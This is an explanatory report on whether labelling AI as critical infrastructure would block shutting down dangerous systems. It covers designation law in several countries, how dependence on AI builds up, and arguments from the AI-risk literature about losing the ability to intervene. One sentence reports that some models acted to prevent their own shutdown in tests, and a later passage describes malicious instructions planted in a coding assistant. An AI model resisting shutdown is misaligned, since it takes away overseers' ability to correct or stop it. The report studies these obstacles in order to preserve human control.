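# Critical infrastructure designation as a barrier to shutting down AI systems

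## What does it mean to shut down an AI system, and why might a label prevent it?

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets, such as electricity grids, water supply and payment networks, whose loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy, public health or safety. A government designates a sector, company or asset by formally placing it in that category. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urges the US president to designate artificial intelligence as critical infrastructure. AI can also acquire the less formal status of a national-security asset, which is a system that the state treats as necessary to defence or intelligence, whether or not any law names it as such. Both kinds of status exist to keep important things working, which raises the question of whether anyone could still switch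 off an AI system that turned out to be dangerous or that people no longer wanted.

Shutting down an AI system is often technically easy. Most users reach a large AI model over the internet, and the model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop answering requests within hours. Anthropic did this with two Claude models on the day a US government order arrived, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for systems that run only in data centres, but leaves open whether it is feasible at all for systems that have spread across personal computers.

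Even when a developer can shut down an AI system, the institutions that depend on it may be unable to accept the consequences. Suppose a hospital has used a hosted model for three years to sort incoming referrals by urgency. The staff who once did the sorting have moved to other jobs, and nobody has rehearsed doing it by hand. The developer can disable the model this afternoon, but the hospital cannot replace it by tonight, so some urgent patients will wait longer.

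Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats this gap as a legal problem as much as an engineering one. Perez argues that stopping a system depends on rules about who may act, what evidence justifies acting and whose knowledge counts, as well as on a switch. He tested the idea on some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element varied with the type of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone had a practical means of intervening but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for systems that act with little supervision, the technical capacity was mostly absent. These proportions are rough because they rest on judgements about what could have happened,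 but they give some reason to examine legal and institutional barriers as well as technical ones.

### Four degrees of stopping

Debate about AI "kill switches" tends to treat shutdown as a single act. In practice there are at least four degrees of it.

Shutdown means the suspension, withdrawal or decommissioning of a deployed system. Suspension pauses the whole service, with the expectation that it will resume. Withdrawal removes the system from use without that expectation, although the developer may keep the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produced) and could restore it later. Decommissioning retires the system permanently. A restriction is not a shutdown, because it limits only some uses while the service continues. For example, a developer might block requests about breaking into computers or close the service to certain users.

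The degrees of shutdown matter because they disrupt users to very different extents. The hospital might get through a two-hour suspension with paper forms and some overtime. A withdrawal would force it to hire people or buy another system, and it would need months of warning to do either well. A restriction might not affect the hospital at all, or it could remove the one function the hospital relied on, which would be as disruptive as a withdrawal. A restriction can also turn into a suspension, because a developer that cannot tell its users apart may have to suspend everyone to restrict a few.

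The speed of a shutdown is a separate matter from its degree. Perez compares AI with older machines that the law has had to stop. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and doing so is generally safe. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the process down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the network. An AI system that only drafts letters is close to the escalator, but one that helps balance a power grid is more like the plant and the railway. Ordering the grid system to be stopped "immediately" could be a mistake even if the decision to stop it was right.

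### Model, product, company and data centre

An order to shut down an AI system must also specify what to stop, and "the AI system" is rarely specific enough. Perez separates the model from the program around it. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces only a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connection will stop the emails, whatever the model produces. The commercial arrangement adds further layers, because the product, the company that sells it and the data centre that runs it may all have different owners.

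| What stops | How it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The developer no longer serves it | The developer's other models; products that can switch to a different model; copies that others hold |
| A product | The vendor closes it or revokes its access to accounts and tools | The model underneath, and every other product built on it |
| A company | Insolvency, a court order or a ban ends its business | Models whose weights a buyer, a government or the public already has |
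| A data centre | The operator cuts its power or network connection | Copies of the same model in other data centres |

Stopping the wrong object can disrupt other work and still fail to stop the model. Cutting power to a data centre to halt one model would also halt unrelated customers' work there, while a copy of the model might keep running elsewhere. Similarly, protecting the AI sector or a building as critical need not mean protecting everything that runs inside it. ARI divides the sector into four parts: the development of models and their software, the data centres that run them, the design and manufacture of chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. A government could regard a data centre as critical and still want a particular model removed from its servers.

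Concentration makes the separation harder to maintain. ARI points out that only a handful of providers build the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on which other sectors depend. ARI is concerned that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Withdrawing one model could likewise affect many products at once, including products whose users have never heard of the developer.

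### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress adopted the U.S. definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, and it is now codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c. The term covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on the country's security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

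The words "or virtual" mean the definition can include software. More importantly, the test depends only on what would happen if the system were lost, not on whether it is safe, well run or wanted. A dangerous AI system could therefore fully meet the definition, and would meet it more clearly as people relied on it more.

The same section declares a national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect", manageable and minimally harmful. On a plain reading, disruption includes a deliberate shutdown as well as an attack. Apart from the policy and the definition, though, the section mainly sets up a federal centre to model and analyse infrastructure. It does not order any owner to keep a system running or require anyone to ask permission before turning one off. Any such obligation would have to come from another law.

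AI can meet this definition in two ways, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first is as a component of something that is already critical. ARI cites two reports from 2024 that describe such uses. The Treasury reported that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and the Department of Energy reported that researchers and companies have long applied machine learning to data from meters, sensors and power plants. In these cases the payment system and the grid are the infrastructure. A grid operator with a duty to supply electricity has no duty to use a particular model to do so, and may remove the model whenever something else can do the work.

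AI can also count as infrastructure in its own right, which is what ARI wants the government to recognise. The status would then exist to prevent the model itself from being stopped, even if every power station and hospital had an alternative to it. This kind of label is the more plausible obstacle to a shutdown, though how much it would hinder one depends on what comes with it.

### Three ways that status could block a shutdown

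A label could prevent a shutdown most directly through law. A continuity duty is a legal obligation to keep a service running, or to get permission before ending it. A developer under such a duty could break the law by withdrawing a model, even if it were willing and able to do so. A government that wanted to halt a model might also be unable to order it if no statute gave it that power.

Politics can block a shutdown that the law allows. An official who orders a widely used system offline will have to answer for the cancelled appointments and failed payments that follow. Even if the decision was right, the official will have little evidence of the disaster it prevented. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from systems engineering to AI, describes people who recognise that a system should go offline but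 are unwilling to act for economic, operational or psychological reasons. One psychological reason is that decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on an AI project may resist evidence that it has gone wrong. The paper also mentions powerful interests that gain from continued operation.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the immediate losses from restraining the development of more advanced AI become more visible, even where the risks of continuing are larger. It proposes letting existing systems keep running while development stops, which would make restraint politically easier. That compromise helps little when the dangerous system is already in service. Shutting down a deployed system takes away something people have today, so it is likely to be harder to defend than halting development of the next generation.

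The third route is dependence, which is how much a service loses when an AI system stops, given the fallbacks available at that moment. A fallback is another system, another supplier or a manual procedure that can take over the work. Without one, even an official with full legal power and no fear of blame would have to weigh the injuries a shutdown would cause against the danger of leaving the system on. Someone would have to build a replacement, which may take longer than an emergency allows.

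These obstacles reinforce one another. The more people depend on a system, the more disruption officials fear from shutting it down, and legislators who share that fear may impose a continuity duty. It still helps to distinguish the obstacles, because each needs a different remedy.

A formal label could cause any of these obstacles, or it could merely record an existing dependence. If the label causes the obstacles, a system that has it should be noticeably harder to stop than an equally important one that doesn't, and lawmakers could solve much of the problem by drafting designations carefully. If the label only records dependence, refusing to designate AI would change little, because an unlabelled model that thousands of institutions relied on would be just as hard to turn off. Banking, utility regulation, emergency powers and ageing weapons all offer evidence on this question, since governments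 in each field have had to deal with things that others could not easily do without.

A capable AI system might also act to prevent its own shutdown, and Perez notes that some models have done so in controlled tests. That is a different problem from people not stopping a system when they can.

### The worry in the AI risk literature

Writers on AI risk described the dependence problem before designation was a serious prospect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggested that AI systems might become embedded in power grids or the internet. People might then refuse to keep them easy to deactivate, because an easy off switch would also make an essential service less reliable by making it easy for someone to knock out. On this account, the problem begins well before an emergency, when engineers and customers decide how easy the systems should be to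 stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues addressed the objection that humans could simply shut down dangerous AI systems. They argued that shutdown could gradually become disruptive and then potentially impossible. In their account, AI systems take over tasks such as running energy grids and accumulate practical knowledge that is hard to replace, while people delegate more to them and lose the skills to do the work themselves. They added that devoted users might resist a shutdown, much as Bitcoin's supporters would resist an attempt to end it. They recommended keeping AI out of settings where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive or infeasible, such as critical infrastructure.

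This was a forecast supported by analogies and invented scenarios, and it said that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk it discussed. It also moved quickly from calling shutdown "costly" to calling it "impossible", although many things are closed even when closing them is costly. The advice to keep AI out of critical infrastructure is now dated, because banks and grid operators already use so much of it.

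In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) made a more guarded version of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They accept that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard. They argue that it works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence on the system undermines the last condition. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, staff who retain the relevant expertise and tested changeover procedures can all make stopping less disruptive.

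They summarise the capacity to intervene, C_int, in a formula, simplified here to one letter per factor:

C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

L is the ability to locate the dangerous process, O is how observable its behaviour is, and A is the availability of effective authority to intervene. I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant components, D is how much important functions depend on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. The expression is effectively a checklist. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the function's form or a way to measure its inputs, so it cannot be used to show that one system is harder to stop than another.

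It is still useful as a checklist. Legal obstacles would appear under A, and dependence under D and B. Political reluctance has no term of its own, although a system also keeps running when an official has the authority to shut it down and chooses not to. The word "independent" in the definition of B matters because a second copy of the same model could restore the hospital's referral service within minutes of a shutdown, but it would also bring back whatever had made the first copy dangerous.

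## Is AI critical infrastructure in law, and what does that status change?

As of December 2026, AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the US government has designated as critical infrastructure, although some of the companies and buildings that AI depends on already belong to one of those sectors. Designation can bring access to federal help and information, as well as reporting duties, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to keep a system running. Chinese law comes closer to imposing such an obligation than American, British or EU law does.

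### How the United States designates a sector

The statute that defines critical infrastructure does not list sectors. Presidents set the list by directive, and the current list dates from 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the sectors as a framework for voluntary partnerships between the government and the companies that own much of the infrastructure. Owners and operators mostly identify themselves as members of a sector.

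Each sector has a lead agency, officially called a "sector risk management agency", which works with the industry on threats and weaknesses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the system and acts as the lead agency for many sectors on the department's behalf.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
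| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

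President Biden renewed this arrangement in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the 16 sectors. He directed agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum security requirements, a departure from the voluntary approach that had prevailed since the 1990s. He also directed CISA to list "systemically important entities", meaning organisations whose infrastructure could cause cascading national harm if it were disrupted or malfunctioned. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) pointed out that the next administration could rescind or modify the memorandum without Congress.

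The Trump administration has since changed much of the system around the memorandum. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure risks in confidence, and President Trump ordered new policies that would give states and localities more of the work. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that final guidance from the resulting review was not due until June 2026. In July 2026 DHS proposed a replacement framework called ANCHOR-CI (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

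Congress had meanwhile asked how the government should decide on new sectors. CISA answered in a report of November 2021 with a four-part test. In ARI's summary, a candidate should meet these conditions:

1. Its assets, systems or networks belong together because they do similar work for the country's economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
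3. Existing regulation, policies and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

The second condition largely repeats the statute. The third and fourth are harder to meet, because a vital industry can fail them if another regulator already regulates it adequately. None of the four concerns whether the government might later want to shut down what it designates.

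### Why space and the bioeconomy missed out

CISA proposed applying the test to two candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries built on biological materials and processes). In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, supported designating space systems a critical sector. It argued that adversaries had already attacked and spied on these systems and that other critical sectors depended on them.

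Biden did not make space or the bioeconomy a critical infrastructure sector in 2024. According to ARI, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough to need one.

ARI believes AI would succeed where these two failed. It argues that existing agencies already regulate the core of both fields, while no comparable authority covers AI at the scale required. It adds that AI has unique weaknesses, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning (deliberate corruption) of training data. This is a fair answer on the bioeconomy but less convincing on space, where the reason officials gave was that other sectors had thoroughly absorbed the technology. ARI itself presents evidence that banks, grid operators and federal agencies all use AI, so the same could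 be said of AI.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) still described designation as something AI industry groups wanted but did not have. But the existing sectors already cover much of the industry. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers. It also includes data centres, according to *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 analysis by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University. On an ordinary reading, a company that develops a large model and sells access to it is both a software developer and a service provider.

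The government could also extend critical infrastructure coverage of AI without creating a seventeenth sector. In January 2017, the Secretary of Homeland Security did this for elections by making election systems a subsector of government facilities. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that ANCHOR-CI offers another route by allowing CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors.

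CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has resisted calling AI itself critical infrastructure. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he told an airport security conference, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He was referring to data centres and communications networks, and described AI as derived from them. He also said CISA was moving away from whole sectors towards the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm.

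Under Andersen's position, only the building and the cables would be critical, so a government would be freer to stop a model. The separation between facility and model is clearest in a data centre with many tenants. It is less meaningful where a developer has built a data centre mainly to run its own models, because the facility's importance then comes largely from those models.

AI is getting some of the usual benefits of designation without being designated. In February 2026 CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Andersen had discussed plans for an AI information-sharing centre like those of established sectors. It is much less clear who would lead an AI sector. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI group, and experts told him the omission could hamper CISA's work with infrastructure operators.

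### The case for a separate AI sector

The case ARI published in August 2026 is mainly about the risk of attack. An adversary could poison training data, steal model weights, or extract a model's abilities by training a copy on its answers to a large number of queries. ARI also cites a physical attack, Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Data centres also rely on a small number of substations, large power transformers and internet exchange points. Some of these are lightly guarded, and a large transformer can take months or years to replace.

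AI companies have commercial reasons to defend themselves and can guard their own model weights, but ARI argues that they cannot secure the regional grid or gather intelligence on foreign governments. ARI wants the president to issue a new memorandum that would create a critical infrastructure sector for AI and give it a lead agency with the power to coordinate security standards. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's proposal, told Johnson that CISA was the best candidate because its remit already spans departments.

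ARI also wants the government to identify systemically important entities within AI. This could matter more than the sector label because it would single out particular organisations, probably including the few that build the most widely used models. The list would help the government decide where to direct federal resources and apply security standards first. Regulators require the largest banks to plan for their own failure, but NSM-22 does not require this of systemically important entities, and ARI does not propose such a requirement.

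Former officials whom Johnson interviewed were more doubtful about the need for a new AI sector than about AI's importance. Matt Hayden, who oversaw infrastructure risk at DHS, expects the government eventually to cover the most advanced models, whether through a new sector or existing ones such as information technology. He predicted that agencies would fight over who leads, since the Treasury and the Commerce Department have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated in time. But he warned that the present sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so adding another on the same model might achieve little.

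The Mercatus Center objects that the category has become too broad to be useful. CISA's description of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, perfume and vehicle paint, and the commercial sector includes casinos, hotels and about 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. The Center calculates from CISA documents that three of the 16 sectors together represent more than half the US economy. It considers this breadth tolerable for sharing warnings, the original purpose, but dangerous as a basis for regulation.

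The Mercatus Center was writing about rules for AI used inside critical infrastructure, before anyone was pressing hard to make AI its own sector, but its point also applies to an AI sector. A label that covers both a nuclear plant and a perfume factory is little help in judging whether either can safely close. Mercatus prefers a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, which is close to what ARI wants within AI.

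Boguslaw objects to designation on civil liberties grounds. Unnamed sources told him that it would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics, because AI companies and federal law enforcement would share more information about US citizens. Anonymous predictions are weak evidence of what an administration would do, but the mechanism is plausible because sharing information about threats is central to the partnership system, and a data centre's owner may see its opponents as a threat. Some monitoring already happens without designation. The American Prospect (2026), which also published Boguslaw's article, had reported in August that the private intelligence firm RANE was offering briefings on hostility to the technology sector. If designation led officials to treat protest as a security problem, it would weaken the people most likely to demand that an unwanted system be switched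 off.

### What designation does, instrument by instrument

Information sharing is the oldest part of the system. Each sector has had a council of companies and a council of government agencies, and many have a centre that circulates warnings among members. Until 2025 the councils could meet under an exemption from federal open-meeting rules, so that companies could admit weaknesses without making them public. Participation is voluntary and does not oblige a company to keep its service running, so an AI developer that takes part could still withdraw its model.

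The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the detailed rule is final. CISA proposed that rule in April 2024, and DHS was still arranging meetings to hear comments on it in February 2026. ARI wants AI designated as critical infrastructure partly to bring it under this law. Many AI companies may be covered anyway, because the proposed rule would apply to larger organisations in any existing critical infrastructure sector, including information technology.

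A duty to report incidents does not require a company to keep its systems online. These reports also would not necessarily show that a model needed to be stopped. Congress wrote the law for cyberattacks and ransomware, so a model that behaved dangerously without an intruder might never trigger a report.

Designation also gives an industry priority for help. Hayden told Johnson that it marks an industry as part of a function that the population and the economy depend on. The benefits include incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Any legal duty that comes with this priority tends to fall on whoever provides the help. Under the federal Telecommunications Service Priority programme, for example, a phone company must repair an enrolled organisation's lines before those of ordinary customers, but the organisation remains free to stop using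 them. But all this assistance is meant to restore service quickly, so after a deliberate shutdown the responders would need clear instructions to leave the system off.

Security standards could come closer to a continuity duty. NSM-22 pushed agencies towards compulsory minimum requirements, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy read it as an admission that voluntary measures had not been successful enough. In *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned infrastructure owners of new security and information-sharing obligations. But a presidential memorandum cannot give an agency regulatory power that Congress has withheld, so Biden also told agencies to identify any further authority they needed. An agency with the necessary power could require a model to be available for a set proportion of the year, and withdrawing the model might then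 break the rule. That obligation would come from the agency's statute, and Congress could write such a statute for an industry that has not been designated critical infrastructure.

Other federal powers each apply under their own conditions. ARI hopes a lead agency would coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, along with financing and faster construction permits. The Energy Secretary can order electricity companies to take emergency measures when the president declares a grid security emergency, but under a separate law with its own definition of "critical electric infrastructure". Federal sentencing guidelines provide longer sentences for computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure. That could affect a hacker, or an employee acting without authority, who forced a model offline, but not a developer that lawfully switched off its own system.

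### Does designation oblige anyone to keep a system running?

None of these instruments requires continued operation merely because a sector is listed. This reading can be checked against the industries already on the list.

Casinos, hotels and shopping centres have for years belonged to the commercial facilities sector, which is designated as critical infrastructure, and their owners close them without seeking permission from CISA. Electricity companies and banks do face limits on when they can stop operating, but those limits come from utility and banking law rather than from the designation.

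The chemical industry kept its critical infrastructure designation after the law that set binding security rules for it expired. CISA used to enforce compulsory anti-terrorism standards at high-risk chemical plants. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the Senate did not, and the programme expired in July 2023. The sector still had a lead agency, but CISA could only encourage plants to maintain their protections and advise those that wanted help. Since designation alone did not require plants to guard dangerous chemicals, it is unlikely to require anyone to keep an AI model online.

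In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states and cities decide whom to exempt from their closure orders. CISA said the guidelines were advisory, but some states wrote them into their own orders, which gave them legal force there. Some business leaders also cited the guidelines as authority to stay open, and labour groups and local officials contested some of those claims.

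The guidelines helped some businesses resist an order to stop, though they did not compel any business to operate. An AI designation could have a similar effect. A legislature drafting a law to suspend dangerous models might exempt critical infrastructure without considering that the most widely used models would qualify. A court might also treat the label as evidence that a shutdown would harm the public. This seems a more realistic legal danger than a hidden duty to keep operating, and lawmakers could avoid it by stating in the designation that the status gives no protection from a safety order.

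### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments attach different consequences to similar labels. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition to the category since 2015. The EU has two directives from 2022, NIS2 for cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive for other threats to essential services, such as sabotage and natural disasters. China's State Council issued regulations on critical information infrastructure in 2021, building on the country's Cybersecurity Law.

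| Regime | How far it reaches AI | What the status brings | Continuity duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sector designation | Data centres and software companies through the information technology sector; no AI sector | Information sharing, federal help, planned incident reporting | None from designation alone |
| UK critical national infrastructure | Data centres, but not models as such | A dedicated government team, priority access to security agencies, coordination in emergencies | None from designation alone |
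| EU NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre providers; a developer that offers a model as a cloud service may qualify | Security measures, backup and recovery plans, a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | A duty to plan for interruptions, but no general ban on ending a service |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Digital infrastructure is a listed sector, but exempt from the main operator duties | Risk assessments, resilience measures and incident reports in most other sectors | A duty to prepare for recovery, but no general ban on ending a service |
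| China's critical information infrastructure rules | Any important network or information system that a regulator identifies | A security department, yearly risk assessments, incident reports, security review of some purchases | Infrastructure must be able to support continuous operation; an operator that dissolves must follow its regulator's instructions |

The British measure resembles the American one. Ministers announced it as policy, and it put no new legal duties on data-centre owners. In November 2025 the government introduced a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set security and reporting rules for larger data centres.

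NIS2 is binding and aims partly at continuity, so covered companies must manage backups, disaster recovery and crises. A hospital covered by the directive should therefore have some plan for losing a supplier, which would make it easier to withdraw a model. If an essential entity ignores earlier enforcement measures, authorities can also temporarily suspend the certification or authorisation for some or all of its services, or ask the relevant body or court to do so. EU lawmakers evidently saw no contradiction between calling a service essential and allowing its suspension. However, this power is of little use against a service that needs no authorisation.

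China's rules give the state the most influence over shutting down a system. Regulators decide which systems qualify as critical infrastructure and notify the operators. An operator that merges, splits or dissolves must report promptly and deal with the infrastructure as its regulator requires, so a failing company could not simply turn off a designated system. The rule is less clear about a healthy company that wants to retire one model, because it refers to changes in the operator, not in its products. It also restrains the company more than the state, since a regulator that wanted a model shut down could use the same powers to help do so.

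### Would designation make a shutdown easier or harder?

Several of ARI's proposals for defence against attack could also help someone withdraw a dangerous model. A developer knows its direct customers but may not know which hospitals use a product that one of those customers built on the model. Asset mapping could identify some of these indirect users. A lead agency could then warn the hospitals and tell the developer which services needed time to switch. Kolasky similarly told Johnson that understanding how each sector uses and depends on AI would remain an important task.

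The maps could also prevent physical damage. ARI notes that if a cluster of large data centres disconnects unexpectedly, the sudden drop in electricity demand can destabilise a regional grid. An official who wanted to halt a model by cutting a data centre's power would need to know this beforehand and reduce the load in stages.

NSM-22's definition of a systemically important entity is also helpful because, unlike the 2001 statute, it refers to "malfunction" as well as disruption. Officials who compile the list of these entities therefore have reason to consider what would happen if a widely used model kept running but went wrong.

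Past attempts to map infrastructure suggest caution about these benefits. DHS's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when the department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list had shrunk to 1,404 assets by May 2021, but CISA itself and others told GAO that it was of little use. Some states said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure. It would be harder to trace software whose suppliers change every few months than to count physical assets such as dams.

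CISA is also poorly placed to take on the work. It has lost about a third of its staff and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reported that CISA never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025 and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. In September 2026, the agency was looking for general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who specialize in one sector, according to *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026). Generalists can move between emergencies, but they are less likely to know which hospital software would fail without a particular AI model.

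A better-staffed agency might still become an obstacle. Its officials would work with AI companies every week, and an outage would count as their failure. The companies would want to keep the free services and perhaps faster permits they gained. If a safety body then proposed withdrawing a major model, the government would get most of its advice on the consequences from an agency whose job was to prevent them. Officials might be right to warn of the harm, but they would have less reason to look for ways to make it bearable. This argument rests on incentives, because no study has measured whether designated industries are harder to close than comparable ones without the label. During the pandemic, however, businesses did use such a label against closure orders when they could.

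The effect of designation depends largely on whether the government tries to protect assets or functions. The Congressional Research Service describes both approaches in infrastructure policy. The first identifies vital assets and hardens them. The second protects functions, such as delivering electricity, by adding redundancy and contingency plans so that any single asset becomes less critical. For the hospital that sorts its referrals with a hosted model, the first approach would mean guarding the model and the data centre that runs it. The second would mean making sure that urgent patients reached a doctor whichever model was running, even if none was.

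The function-based approach would prepare the hospital for a shutdown almost as a by-product. Recent US policy leans toward protecting individual assets instead. NSM-22 gave them more weight than its predecessor did, and Andersen's "crown jewels" continue in that direction. ARI's proposals combine the two approaches but don't require the hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI to keep a fallback. Without that requirement, designation could improve a model's defenses against attackers without making its users any better prepared to lose it.

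## How does dependence raise the cost of switching a system off?

Dependence makes a shutdown more harmful because users lose more on each day without the system and need longer to get something else working. The daily losses and the replacement time can both grow without any change in the law, and often nobody decides that they should.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is already becoming essential in the United States to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, followed a year of research on AI in critical infrastructure. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in while a system is running or to go back to working without it.

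They also argue that safeguards have to come now because the spread of AI through infrastructure will later make it difficult and "prohibitively costly" to change course. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This is good evidence that a technology is harder to secure once operators have built it in, but less direct evidence that it is harder to remove, since utilities have mostly tried to protect their connections rather than give them up.

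### How a tool becomes hard to remove

Adopting an AI tool can be cheap. In the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported mature use of generative AI and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software). A department can approve a sum like that without anyone asking how the firm would later manage without the tool. Removing the tool is easy at first, because the people who used to do the work are still there and remember how.

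The older procedure then falls out of use. Essential industries used to upgrade in a predictable sequence of planning, buying, testing and gradual integration. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, competitive pressure and the promise of efficiency have disrupted that pattern. The slower sequence also let operators keep the old method running while they confirmed that the new one worked.

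Firms may also rely on a tool's seller to check it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, that about 100 regulated firms completed in full. Only 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. A firm that doesn't understand a system well will struggle to specify what a replacement must do.

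Staff meanwhile lose practice at working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that withdrew such a tool would, for a while, provide worse care than it did before buying it.

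People also become less watchful. ARI cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight weakens when an automated system offers an answer. The review long predates current AI models, but the problem matters for shutdown because staff who have stopped checking a system's output are less likely to notice that it should be switched off.

Other systems then come to rely on the tool's output. At the hospital that sorts its referrals with a hosted model, the urgency scores might feed the appointment book, the staff rota and the waiting-list figures that managers publish, so disabling the model would interrupt all three.

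An attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, suggests how widely a single product can spread. In July 2025, according to ARI, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Installation doesn't prove dependence, since many programmers could work for a week without their assistant. But anyone who had to withdraw the product quickly would have had very little idea which users depended on it.

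Firms may eventually have few suppliers left to turn to. In the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three made up 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The categories may not match exactly, so the rise from 73% to 79% is only a rough sign of growing concentration.

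The 2024 figures show more clearly that concentration was much greater in the cloud than in the models. A bank could therefore hold contracts with several model developers and still depend on one cloud company to run all their models. The two markets are also becoming less distinct. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes global technology companies that offer both the models and the infrastructure to train and run them. The Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, warns that this gives these companies a high degree of control over computing power, data storage and access to models.

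None of this is inevitable, but the safeguards that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, such as independent fallbacks and staff who keep their expertise, cost money to maintain and have no visible benefit until the system is shut down.

### Common use and essential use
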